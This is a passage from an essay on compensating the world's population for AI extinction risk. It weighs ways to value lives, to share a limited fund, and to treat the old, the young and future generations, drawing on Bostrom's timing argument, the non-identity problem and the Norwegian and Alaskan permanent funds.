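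Later practice mostly followed the critics in valuing lives equally across countries, but at a lower value than they wanted. In 2001 the IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* described analysts applying one average value to all countries, which one study put at about $1 million. This gives extra weight to what poorer people are willing to pay. The IPCC (2007) summed up the earlier advice as a way to "treat all human beings as equal". Governments were already doing this within their own countries. Bressler and Heal note that the United States and the United Kingdom use a single average for their own populations, so when they assess a new safety rule, they value a banker's life and a cleaner's equally.

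Placing a lower value on lives in a poor country can make sense when that country pays for its own safety. If it had to spend $14.1 million of its own money for each life it saved on the roads, it would have to give up food and clinics that its people want more. A lower value protects them from that. Unequal values could also be acceptable if the people who bear a danger actually receive compensation for it. But when Americans burn fuel and people in Niger die of the heat decades later, the people of Niger get neither the energy nor any money.

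Bressler and Heal expect the same question to arise over safety rules for laboratories whose germs could start a pandemic, and AI is a similar case. The girl isn't choosing how to spend her family's income, so the argument for respecting her tight budget doesn't apply. Placing a low value on her life would mainly benefit the developers, who could endanger a poor person more cheaply than a rich one.

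### A bill for nine years of world output

Valuing everyone equally creates a different problem, which is that nobody could pay the compensation. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026. The table shows what 8.2 billion people would be owed for a 1% risk of death from AI, at several prices.

| Value of one expected death | Owed to each person | World total | Years of world output |
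|---|---|---|---|
| US central value, $14.1 million | $141,000 | $1,156 trillion | 9.2 |
| US low value, $6.6 million | $66,000 | $541 trillion | 4.3 |
| In proportion to each person's income | 20 months' income | $210 trillion | 1.7 |
| Millbrook's price, $2 million | $20,000 | $164 trillion | 1.3 |
| The 2001 world average, $1 million | $10,000 | $82 trillion | 0.6 |

The income-based row follows from the nurse's figures. Her $141,000 is about 20 months of her income, so if everyone's amount is the same multiple of their income, the total is about 20 months of world income. The last row would be higher if adjusted for inflation since 1999.

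The smallest of these bills is ten times the $8 trillion that the frontier companies might be worth together. At the central US value, the Sanders fund's $350 billion a year would take about 3,300 years to pay off a single 1% risk. If the risk were 0.1%, each bill would be a tenth as large, but the one in the top row would still equal eleven months of world output.

Governments fought in 1995 over whether to value poorer people's lives less, and that choice also affects how much safety work seems worth funding. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,200 deaths on average. Preventing them is worth $116 billion if every life is given the central US value, but only $21 billion if poorer people's lives are given a lower one.

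Whatever risk remains, the developers can't pay for it in full, and someone has to decide how to share the money there is.

### Four ways to share too little money

Suppose the fund has $350 billion a year, enough to give everyone $43. It could pay everyone that equal sum, pay in proportion to income, make everyone better off by the same amount, or help the worst off first. The table shows what three people would receive under each rule. The figures for the last rule assume the fund divides the money equally among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

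| Rule | Labourer on $1,000 | Girl's family member on $4,250 | Nurse on $85,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sums | $43 | $43 | $43 |
| In proportion to income | $2.80 | $12 | $236 |
| Equal gains in welfare | $2.80 | $12 | $236 |
| Worst off first | $500 | $0 | $0 |

The same sum does much more good for a poorer person than for a richer one. $43 is about sixteen days' income for the labourer, and might pay for school shoes or a course of medicine, but it is only about four and a half hours' income for the nurse. If the same percentage rise in income benefits everyone equally, as economists often assume, the labourer gains about 83 times as much as the nurse.

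If the income-based values were the true debts, paying in proportion to income would treat people the way an insolvent company treats its creditors, with everyone getting the same number of cents for each dollar owed. But most of the money would go to rich countries, and it would be hard to explain to the labourer why he received $2.80 for a risk to his life.

A rule that gives everyone an equal gain in welfare pays richer people more, because an extra dollar does less for them. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*^η to someone with income *c*, where η (eta) measures how quickly that value falls as income rises. For small payments, equal gains then require each payment to be proportional to *c*^η. If η is 1, as assumed above, payments are proportional to income, and the nurse gets 85 times as much as the labourer. If η is 2, she gets 7,225 times as much.

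The principle of helping the worst off first relies on the same fact about money, but its aim is instead to do as much good as possible for those who have least. Under this principle, the $500 goes to the labourer, for whom it is half a year's income, and the girl's family gets nothing.

Equal sums are the best rule for the part of the money meant as compensation. People bear nearly the same risk of extinction, and with equal sums nobody has to check incomes in villages without tax records or put a higher price on one person's life than another's. Equal sums also already favour the poor. On the income-based values, the labourer's claim for a 1% risk is about $1,660, so one year's $43 covers 2.6% of it, compared with 0.03% of the nurse's claim. The nurse's claim is larger mainly because she has more money, not because she has more to lose by dying. The US payments to people who lived near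 the nuclear tests also did not depend on what they earned.

### How the climate fund divides its money

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage has the same problem of too little money for too many claims. Governments agreed in 2022 to create it to help developing countries cope with harm from climate change, but without liability or compensation. It therefore doesn't repay anyone, but it still has to choose among people with good reasons to be paid. Rich countries had pledged almost $800 million but paid in only $321 million, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*, from CVF-V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, compares this with an estimated need of $395 billion in 2025 alone, which works out to eight cents for every $100 needed.

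The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (2025) set aside $250 million for its first two years, 2025 and 2026. According to the UNFCCC, the United Nations' climate secretariat, countries can request grants of $5 million to $20 million, and at least half the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries. The $250 million can therefore cover at most 50 grants, or 12 of the largest size. SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund* adds that the board must balance regions and avoid concentrating money in any one country or group of countries.

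The reserved half nearly prevented an agreement. Third World Network reported that it was one of the two main disputes between developed and developing countries, along with the size of the fund. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and other rich donors wanted the reserved half. It protects some of the weakest countries but leaves less for places such as Pakistan, which belongs to neither group and suffered catastrophic floods in 2022. Belonging to one of the groups is also only a rough guide to need, since some small islands, such as Barbados, are fairly well off.

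The money has been slow to arrive. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), the fund opened its call for proposals late in 2025 and expected to make its first investments by late 2026. In April 2026 its board still hadn't agreed on long-term rules for dividing the money.

An AI fund could copy the compromise by paying out half its money in equal sums and reserving the other half for the extremely poor. From $350 billion, the labourer would get $271, while the girl and the nurse would get $21 each. That would do far more good than equal sums, and everyone would still get something. But the climate fund has a reason to favour certain countries that applies less to AI. Rising seas endanger a low-lying island much more than Germany, whereas extinction would kill everyone in both. Where poverty does make people more likely to die, for instance in a pandemic, a larger payment compensates them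 for the greater risk. Anything beyond that is aid, and in this example it would take half of the girl's compensation.

### The donor's case for helping the poorest

A donor could accept that everyone has a claim and still think equal sums are a waste. Dennis and colleagues cite a projection that 590 million people will still be in extreme poverty in 2030 if current trends continue. An extra dollar does about 85 times as much good for the labourer as for the nurse. The donor would object that the money used to send $43 to every nurse in Ohio could feed hungry children instead.

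This is right as advice about charity. It is also a better defence than the Millbrook factory owner had for his clinic in Highfield, because nobody in Highfield was in danger. The extremely poor are at risk from AI like everyone else, so a gift to them at least reaches people who are owed something. It wouldn't overpay them, because $500 is less than a third of the labourer's claim even on the income-based values. The donor can therefore say that there isn't enough for everyone who is owed and that the neediest of them should come first.

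But debtors usually can't choose which creditors to pay. If a failing company pays the creditors it favours, a court can often take the money back. Many countries put some creditors, such as workers with unpaid wages, ahead of others, but legislators set that order in advance, and the creditors ranked last have still not been paid.

A fund for the poorest would probably leave out the girl in Azerbaijan, because her country is upper-middle-income and has very little extreme poverty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human-rights argument might not help her either, if her basic needs are met. Her remaining claim is that developers put her in danger, and a payment to the labourer would not address that.

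Sending her share elsewhere also makes her pay for poverty relief. About 7.5 billion people are not extremely poor. If the fund gives their $43 each to those who are, it in effect collects a poll tax of $320 billion, and the girl pays as much as a billionaire. A tax of about 0.25% on everyone's income would raise the same amount but take $11 from her and $215 from the nurse. Goodin's objection to the egalitarian who welcomed the house fire applies here too, because withholding compensation takes money from people because someone endangered them, whether or not they can afford to lose it.

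The donor's best answer is that nobody is going to collect that tax. If the only feasible options are $500 for the labourer or $43 for everybody, the girl might agree that the labourer should get the $500. A scheme could let people make that choice by offering to pass their payment on to extremely poor people. About 1.4 billion people live in high-income countries, and if all of them gave up their $43, each extremely poor person would receive another $86. The girl could give up her payment too. But if the donor decides for her, he is giving away money that belongs to her.

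It could still be right not to pay the girl. Someone who spends the $100 he owes a friend on medicine for a dying stranger may have done the right thing, but he still owes the friend $100. AI developers and their founders could likewise admit that they owe the girl for the risk but argue that starving people should come first. They don't make this argument in any of their pledges, because they don't accept that they owe her anything.

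## What is owed to the young and to people not yet born

Equal payments ignore age as well as income. If the girl in Azerbaijan is ten, she would get the same $43 a year as her grandmother, although extinction would take many more years from the girl. Her future children would get nothing until they are born, and by then AI may have badly damaged the world. Nobody can compensate the people who would never be born because of extinction.

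### Age and the date of payment

By the life-years method used earlier for cures, a ten-year-old girl with 65 expected years left loses about eight months of expected life from a 1% risk of death. A 70-year-old with 14 expected years left loses about seven weeks. The girl's loss is between four and five times as large, which looks like a reason to pay her more.

A yearly payment already does this. Suppose it makes every remaining year better by a fraction b. By the earlier formula for payments that only survivors receive, with the loss L now counted in years of life, the total improvement L × b has to equal p × L / (1 − p), so:

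b = p / (1 − p)

At any age, a 1% risk calls for an improvement of about 1% in every remaining year. A girl would get more in total than her grandmother because she would receive it for longer. An equal lump sum for each would instead give the grandmother far more per year of life at stake.

This works only if the benefits start now. If they took 20 years to arrive, the girl would enjoy them for 45 of her 65 years, so each of those years would have to be about 1.5% better. Her grandmother would probably be dead by then, which may not be unfair if the danger also takes 20 years to arrive, because she would miss both. But if AI could help somebody release a virus next year, the grandmother bears that risk now and would probably not live to see the benefits. Pledges without a deadline, such as the Anthropic founders', therefore do little for people in their seventies.

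### Bostrom's case for moving fast

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside future generations and asks only what would be best for the length and quality of existing people's lives. He argues that superintelligence could be a good bet for people alive today even at a very high risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, because people who refuse the operation die too.

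In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens expected life when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

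This holds for any risk below 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 more years to live, the limit would be 33%.

Besides launching now or never, Bostrom models launching after a delay. Safety research lowers the risk each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. For most starting risks and rates of progress, the best delay is at most a few years. Much longer waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify it. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, since researchers will learn most about its safety once they can test it.

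The old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch, and Bostrom's formula can show how much earlier they should want it. The table assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant until the launch.

| Years left without superintelligence | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best to launch once the risk has fallen to | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
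|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 70 | 95% | 11% | 14 years |

People of all ages would agree that launching is better than never launching, but disagree sharply about when. Someone with ten years left would accept a risk more than four times as high as a child should. The real gap is probably wider, because a ten-year-old is much less likely to die in the next 14 years than the constant rate implies. An early launch would therefore put extra risk on the young to benefit the old, and the developers would owe the young more for it.

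Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would bring the best date forward, since people who are poor, ill or close to death have less to lose and more to gain. The view that a life is complete at about 70, so that the young have a stronger claim to more years, would favor a later date. He rejects this view, partly because a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This finding is also a good reason not to dismiss old people's claims to compensation.

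Paying people according to the years they have left would not favour poor countries, even though their populations are younger. Bostrom reports that the average person in a rich country still has more years left, because the gap in life expectancy is larger than the gap in age.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

If Bostrom is right, developers could say that they will compensate the living by saving their lives. For the girl, that depends on whether she gets the treatment, and Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits. Suppose she has a 1% chance of getting it and otherwise lives 40 more years, the average Bostrom uses. Success would then give her an expected 53.6 more years, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 25%. If her chance of treatment were one in 1,000, the highest risk worth taking would be 3%.

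Most people also don't value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. When he gives extra years less weight, the best waiting times get longer, though not dramatically.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future people, whose enormous number was central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. His most important complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement.

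In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, commenters pointed out that living people care about their children and do not want the world to end. Some thought Bostrom had ignored outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Others asked why he gave so little space to extending life through ordinary medical research. Bostrom replied that the existing-people view is not his complete position, and that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

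He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so it would be unfair to read 97% as a recommendation. In any case, the surgery comparison is a weaker defence of the developers than it seems. A surgeon who operates on a stranger without asking, and before sterilising the instruments, owes the patient something even if the operation was better than none. Developers who could have waited until the risk was lower are in much the same position.

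### Would Elvin have been born?

About 130 million children are born each year, so by 2050 roughly a third of the people alive will have been born after 2026. Suppose AI does not cause extinction, but a war fought with AI weapons in the 2040s ruins much of the world. The girl's grandson, Elvin, is born in 2065. He is often hungry and ill, though his life is still worth living. He seems to have an obvious claim against whoever built the AI.

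But without AI he would almost certainly never have existed. AI changed which jobs his parents did, where they lived and when they met. Even a slight change in the moment of conception would probably have meant a different sperm and a different child. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. This puzzle is called the non-identity problem because the two possible futures contain different people.

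Nozick's definition of compensation, which worked for Millbrook, does not work for Elvin. He would not have existed if the developers had never acted, so they have not made him worse off.

Courts already face a version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, some children with serious genetic disorders have sued medical staff for "wrongful life", because proper testing would have let their parents have a different, healthier child. Most courts reject the claim, since the negligence did not leave that child worse off. Similar reasoning threatens the case for reparations for slavery, because the descendants of enslaved people would not exist if history had gone differently.

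The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case that makes this reasoning hard to accept. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract that child would not exist. Few people would conclude that the couple did nothing wrong.

The non-identity problem does not affect the claims of anyone already alive when the developers chose to build. For people born later, *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* argues, about climate policy, that how much a choice changes who is born depends on the alternative. The same is true of AI. A world without frontier AI would soon have almost entirely different children from ours, but if one company had only tested a system for another month, more of the children would probably be the same, at least for the first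 few years.

### What each reply would pay him

Some philosophers accept that people like Elvin have no complaint, so he would be owed nothing. David Heyd, who takes this view, points out that a reckless act usually harms other people as well. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood before having a child may injure the neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway. Similarly, developers who ruined the world would still owe compensation to everyone who was alive beforehand.

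Other philosophers, including Parfit, conclude that one future can be worse than another even if it is worse for no particular person. This explains why developers should avoid bringing about Elvin's world, and it is a strong reason to spend money on safety. But it gives Elvin no claim of his own, because on this view the wrong was not done to him.

A different reply changes what counts as harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a threshold view, on which an act can harm people by bringing them into existence below a decent minimum. Elvin can then complain that he is worse off than he ought to be, even if he is glad to be alive, without claiming that he would otherwise have been better off.

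The threshold also determines how much is owed. If a decent minimum costs $3,000 a year and Elvin has $1,800, he has a claim to $1,200 a year, even if people in a world without AI would have had $10,000. His neighbour, who has $3,500, has no claim. Some philosophers base the threshold on basic needs, while others would set it by comparing future people with each other or with us.

On its own, the threshold view misses obvious harms. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible harms him, even though the man remains far above any minimum. One solution is to use the ordinary comparison for people who would have existed anyway and the threshold for everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice*, this fits how tort law normally understands harm and compensation. An AI scheme would then have to fully compensate people who were alive when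 the developers chose to build, and guarantee a minimum to people born later.

Some duties don't depend on who the recipients turn out to be. A builder who puts rotten beams in a school roof wrongs whichever children are sitting under it when it falls, including children conceived after the school opened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, future people will have needs and rights once they exist, and actions taken now can violate those rights. A scheme could therefore set money aside for whoever is alive at a later date.

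How much to set aside depends on what the duty requires. John Rawls thought generations must save until just institutions are secure, and after that need only preserve them. On his view, keeping courts, schools and hospitals working might matter more than sending Elvin a cheque. In a ruined world, stored grain or a working vaccine factory would be far more valuable than shares in AI companies, which could be worthless.

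| Reply to the non-identity problem | Does Elvin have a claim? | What he should get |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has wronged him | No | Nothing |
| The future is worse, but for nobody in particular | No | Nothing, though developers should have prevented it |
| Harm means falling below a threshold | Yes, if he is below it | Enough to reach the threshold |
| Duties are owed to whoever exists | Yes | Whatever the duty requires, such as working institutions |

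The last two replies complement each other. One explains how Elvin can have a claim before anybody knows who he is, and the other gives a way to measure how large that claim is. They are also easier to believe than the view that nobody has wronged him, because that view would excuse the couple in Kavka's case.

### Who "could be negatively affected"

Bostrom and colleagues say the people AI puts at risk include "at least, all humans who are alive" at the time of the dangerous transition to superintelligence. In their list of policy goals, they add anyone "who could be negatively affected by it".

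Whether the added words cover Elvin depends on the answer to Parfit's problem. If being negatively affected means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, the transition cannot negatively affect him, because he would not exist without it. If it means falling below a decent minimum, the added words do cover him.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the girl's grandmother is covered. She may spend her last ten years at risk from viruses designed with AI and die before anybody builds a superintelligence. She would not be alive at the transition or affected by it. But AI would have raised her chance of serious harm, so a fair scheme should count her.

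Children born after a safe transition get the gains from AI without having faced the risk, so they have no claim to compensation for that risk. They may still have a claim to share in AI's wealth for other reasons, such as the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations.

### Will future people be rich enough already?

Setting money aside for future people can look like taking from the poor to give to the rich. Bostrom and colleagues note that world output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, people would be four times as rich in 70 years, and AI could make growth much faster. An extra dollar would then do much less good for them than it does for the girl today.

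This is a reasonable argument against saving for people who will live in a prosperous future, but any of them born after the danger had passed would have no claim to compensation anyway. Elvin does have a claim, and he exists only in a future where AI went badly and people are poor.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes people ten times as rich as today and a 10% chance that it leaves them with a fifth of today's income. Their expected income is about nine times today's, but that average doesn't show how poor Elvin would be in the second future. Nobody in the rich future could send him anything, because only one of the two futures will happen.

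If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, as the last section assumed, it is worth a tenth as much in the rich future as today and five times as much in the poor one. Before any investment return, a dollar saved is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 of a dollar spent now. About 85% of that value comes from the poor future, which has only a 10% chance. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income instead, a dollar saved is worth 2.5 times as much as one spent now. The best plan would be to hold a reserve that pays out only if things go badly, provided it is in a form that would survive the bad outcome.

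If AI created a rich but permanent dictatorship, the people born into it could be far below any decent minimum of freedom, and a higher income would not make up for that.

### What Norway and Alaska do

A *permanent fund* pays out no more than its return after inflation, so that later generations also receive an income. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders names Norway and Alaska as precedents for its proposed AI fund, but the two limit spending differently.

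Norway puts the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001 its governments have followed a rule that spending from the fund should, over time, match the fund's expected real return. They estimated that return at 4% a year until 2017 and at 3% since. The money goes into the state budget, so Norwegians get it as public services and lower taxes.

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund and not to spend the principal. Under a 2018 law, the state can draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and politicians divide that money between public services and a yearly dividend for residents. Children receive the dividend too, through a parent or guardian, so a baby born this year gets a share of the money from oil that the state sold decades ago.

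Sanders proposes a 5% dividend from a fund that his office values at $7 trillion. Suppose the fund earns 4% a year after inflation. Paying out 5% shrinks it by 1% a year:

$7 trillion × (1 + 0.04 − 0.05) = $6.93 trillion

After about 69 years, half the fund is gone. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, the value per person halves in about 46 years. To keep the value per person constant, the fund has to grow as fast as the population, so it can pay out only 3.5%, or $245 billion in the first year. Shared worldwide, that comes to $30 per person instead of $43.

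The table shows what three people would receive over their lives, in today's money, if the fund paid everyone on Earth.

| Recipient | 5% payout | 3.5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 70-year-old with 14 years left | $540 | $420 |
| Ten-year-old with 65 years left | $1,780 | $1,940 |
| Child born in 50 years who lives for 75 | $910 | $2,240 |

The girl does slightly better under the lower payout, but it would take about 24 years for her yearly payment to exceed the one under the 5% rule. If she could invest the money herself at 4%, the higher payout would be better for her. Most of the cost of overspending falls on people not yet born, who cannot vote against it. Alaska's constitutional protection is therefore safer than a promise that any new government can drop.

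The assumptions about population growth and returns could both be wrong. If the world's population stopped growing, the fund could pay out 4% forever, or $280 billion in the first year. If digital minds counted as recipients, the number of recipients could grow extremely fast, since Bostrom and colleagues expect that owners could copy them very quickly. The 4% return is optimistic by Norway's current standard. At a 3% return, a 5% payout would halve the fund in about 34 years.

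A fund that held only AI shares would be worth little after a disaster, just like a promise that pays only if AI goes well. Norway avoids a similar problem by investing its oil money in thousands of companies around the world. An AI fund could gradually do the same, though selling trillions of dollars' worth of shares would push their price down.

A permanent fund may also be the wrong choice if the danger is temporary. Keeping the fund's value per person constant pays living people $105 billion less in the first year than a 5% payout would. If AI stays dangerous for generations, this is fair, because each generation is paid for the risk it bears. But if the danger ends within 20 years, much of the money owed to today's risk bearers would go to people who never faced the danger. Spending the whole fund over those 20 years would provide about $515 billion a year, or $63 for each person alive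 today.

That would leave nothing for Elvin. If the fund first set aside $1 trillion for people born into a damaged world, it could still pay everyone about $54 a year for 20 years. At a 4% annual return, the reserve would grow to $2.2 trillion in that time. But part of it should go into stored food, medicines and seeds, which would still be useful if the financial system collapsed.
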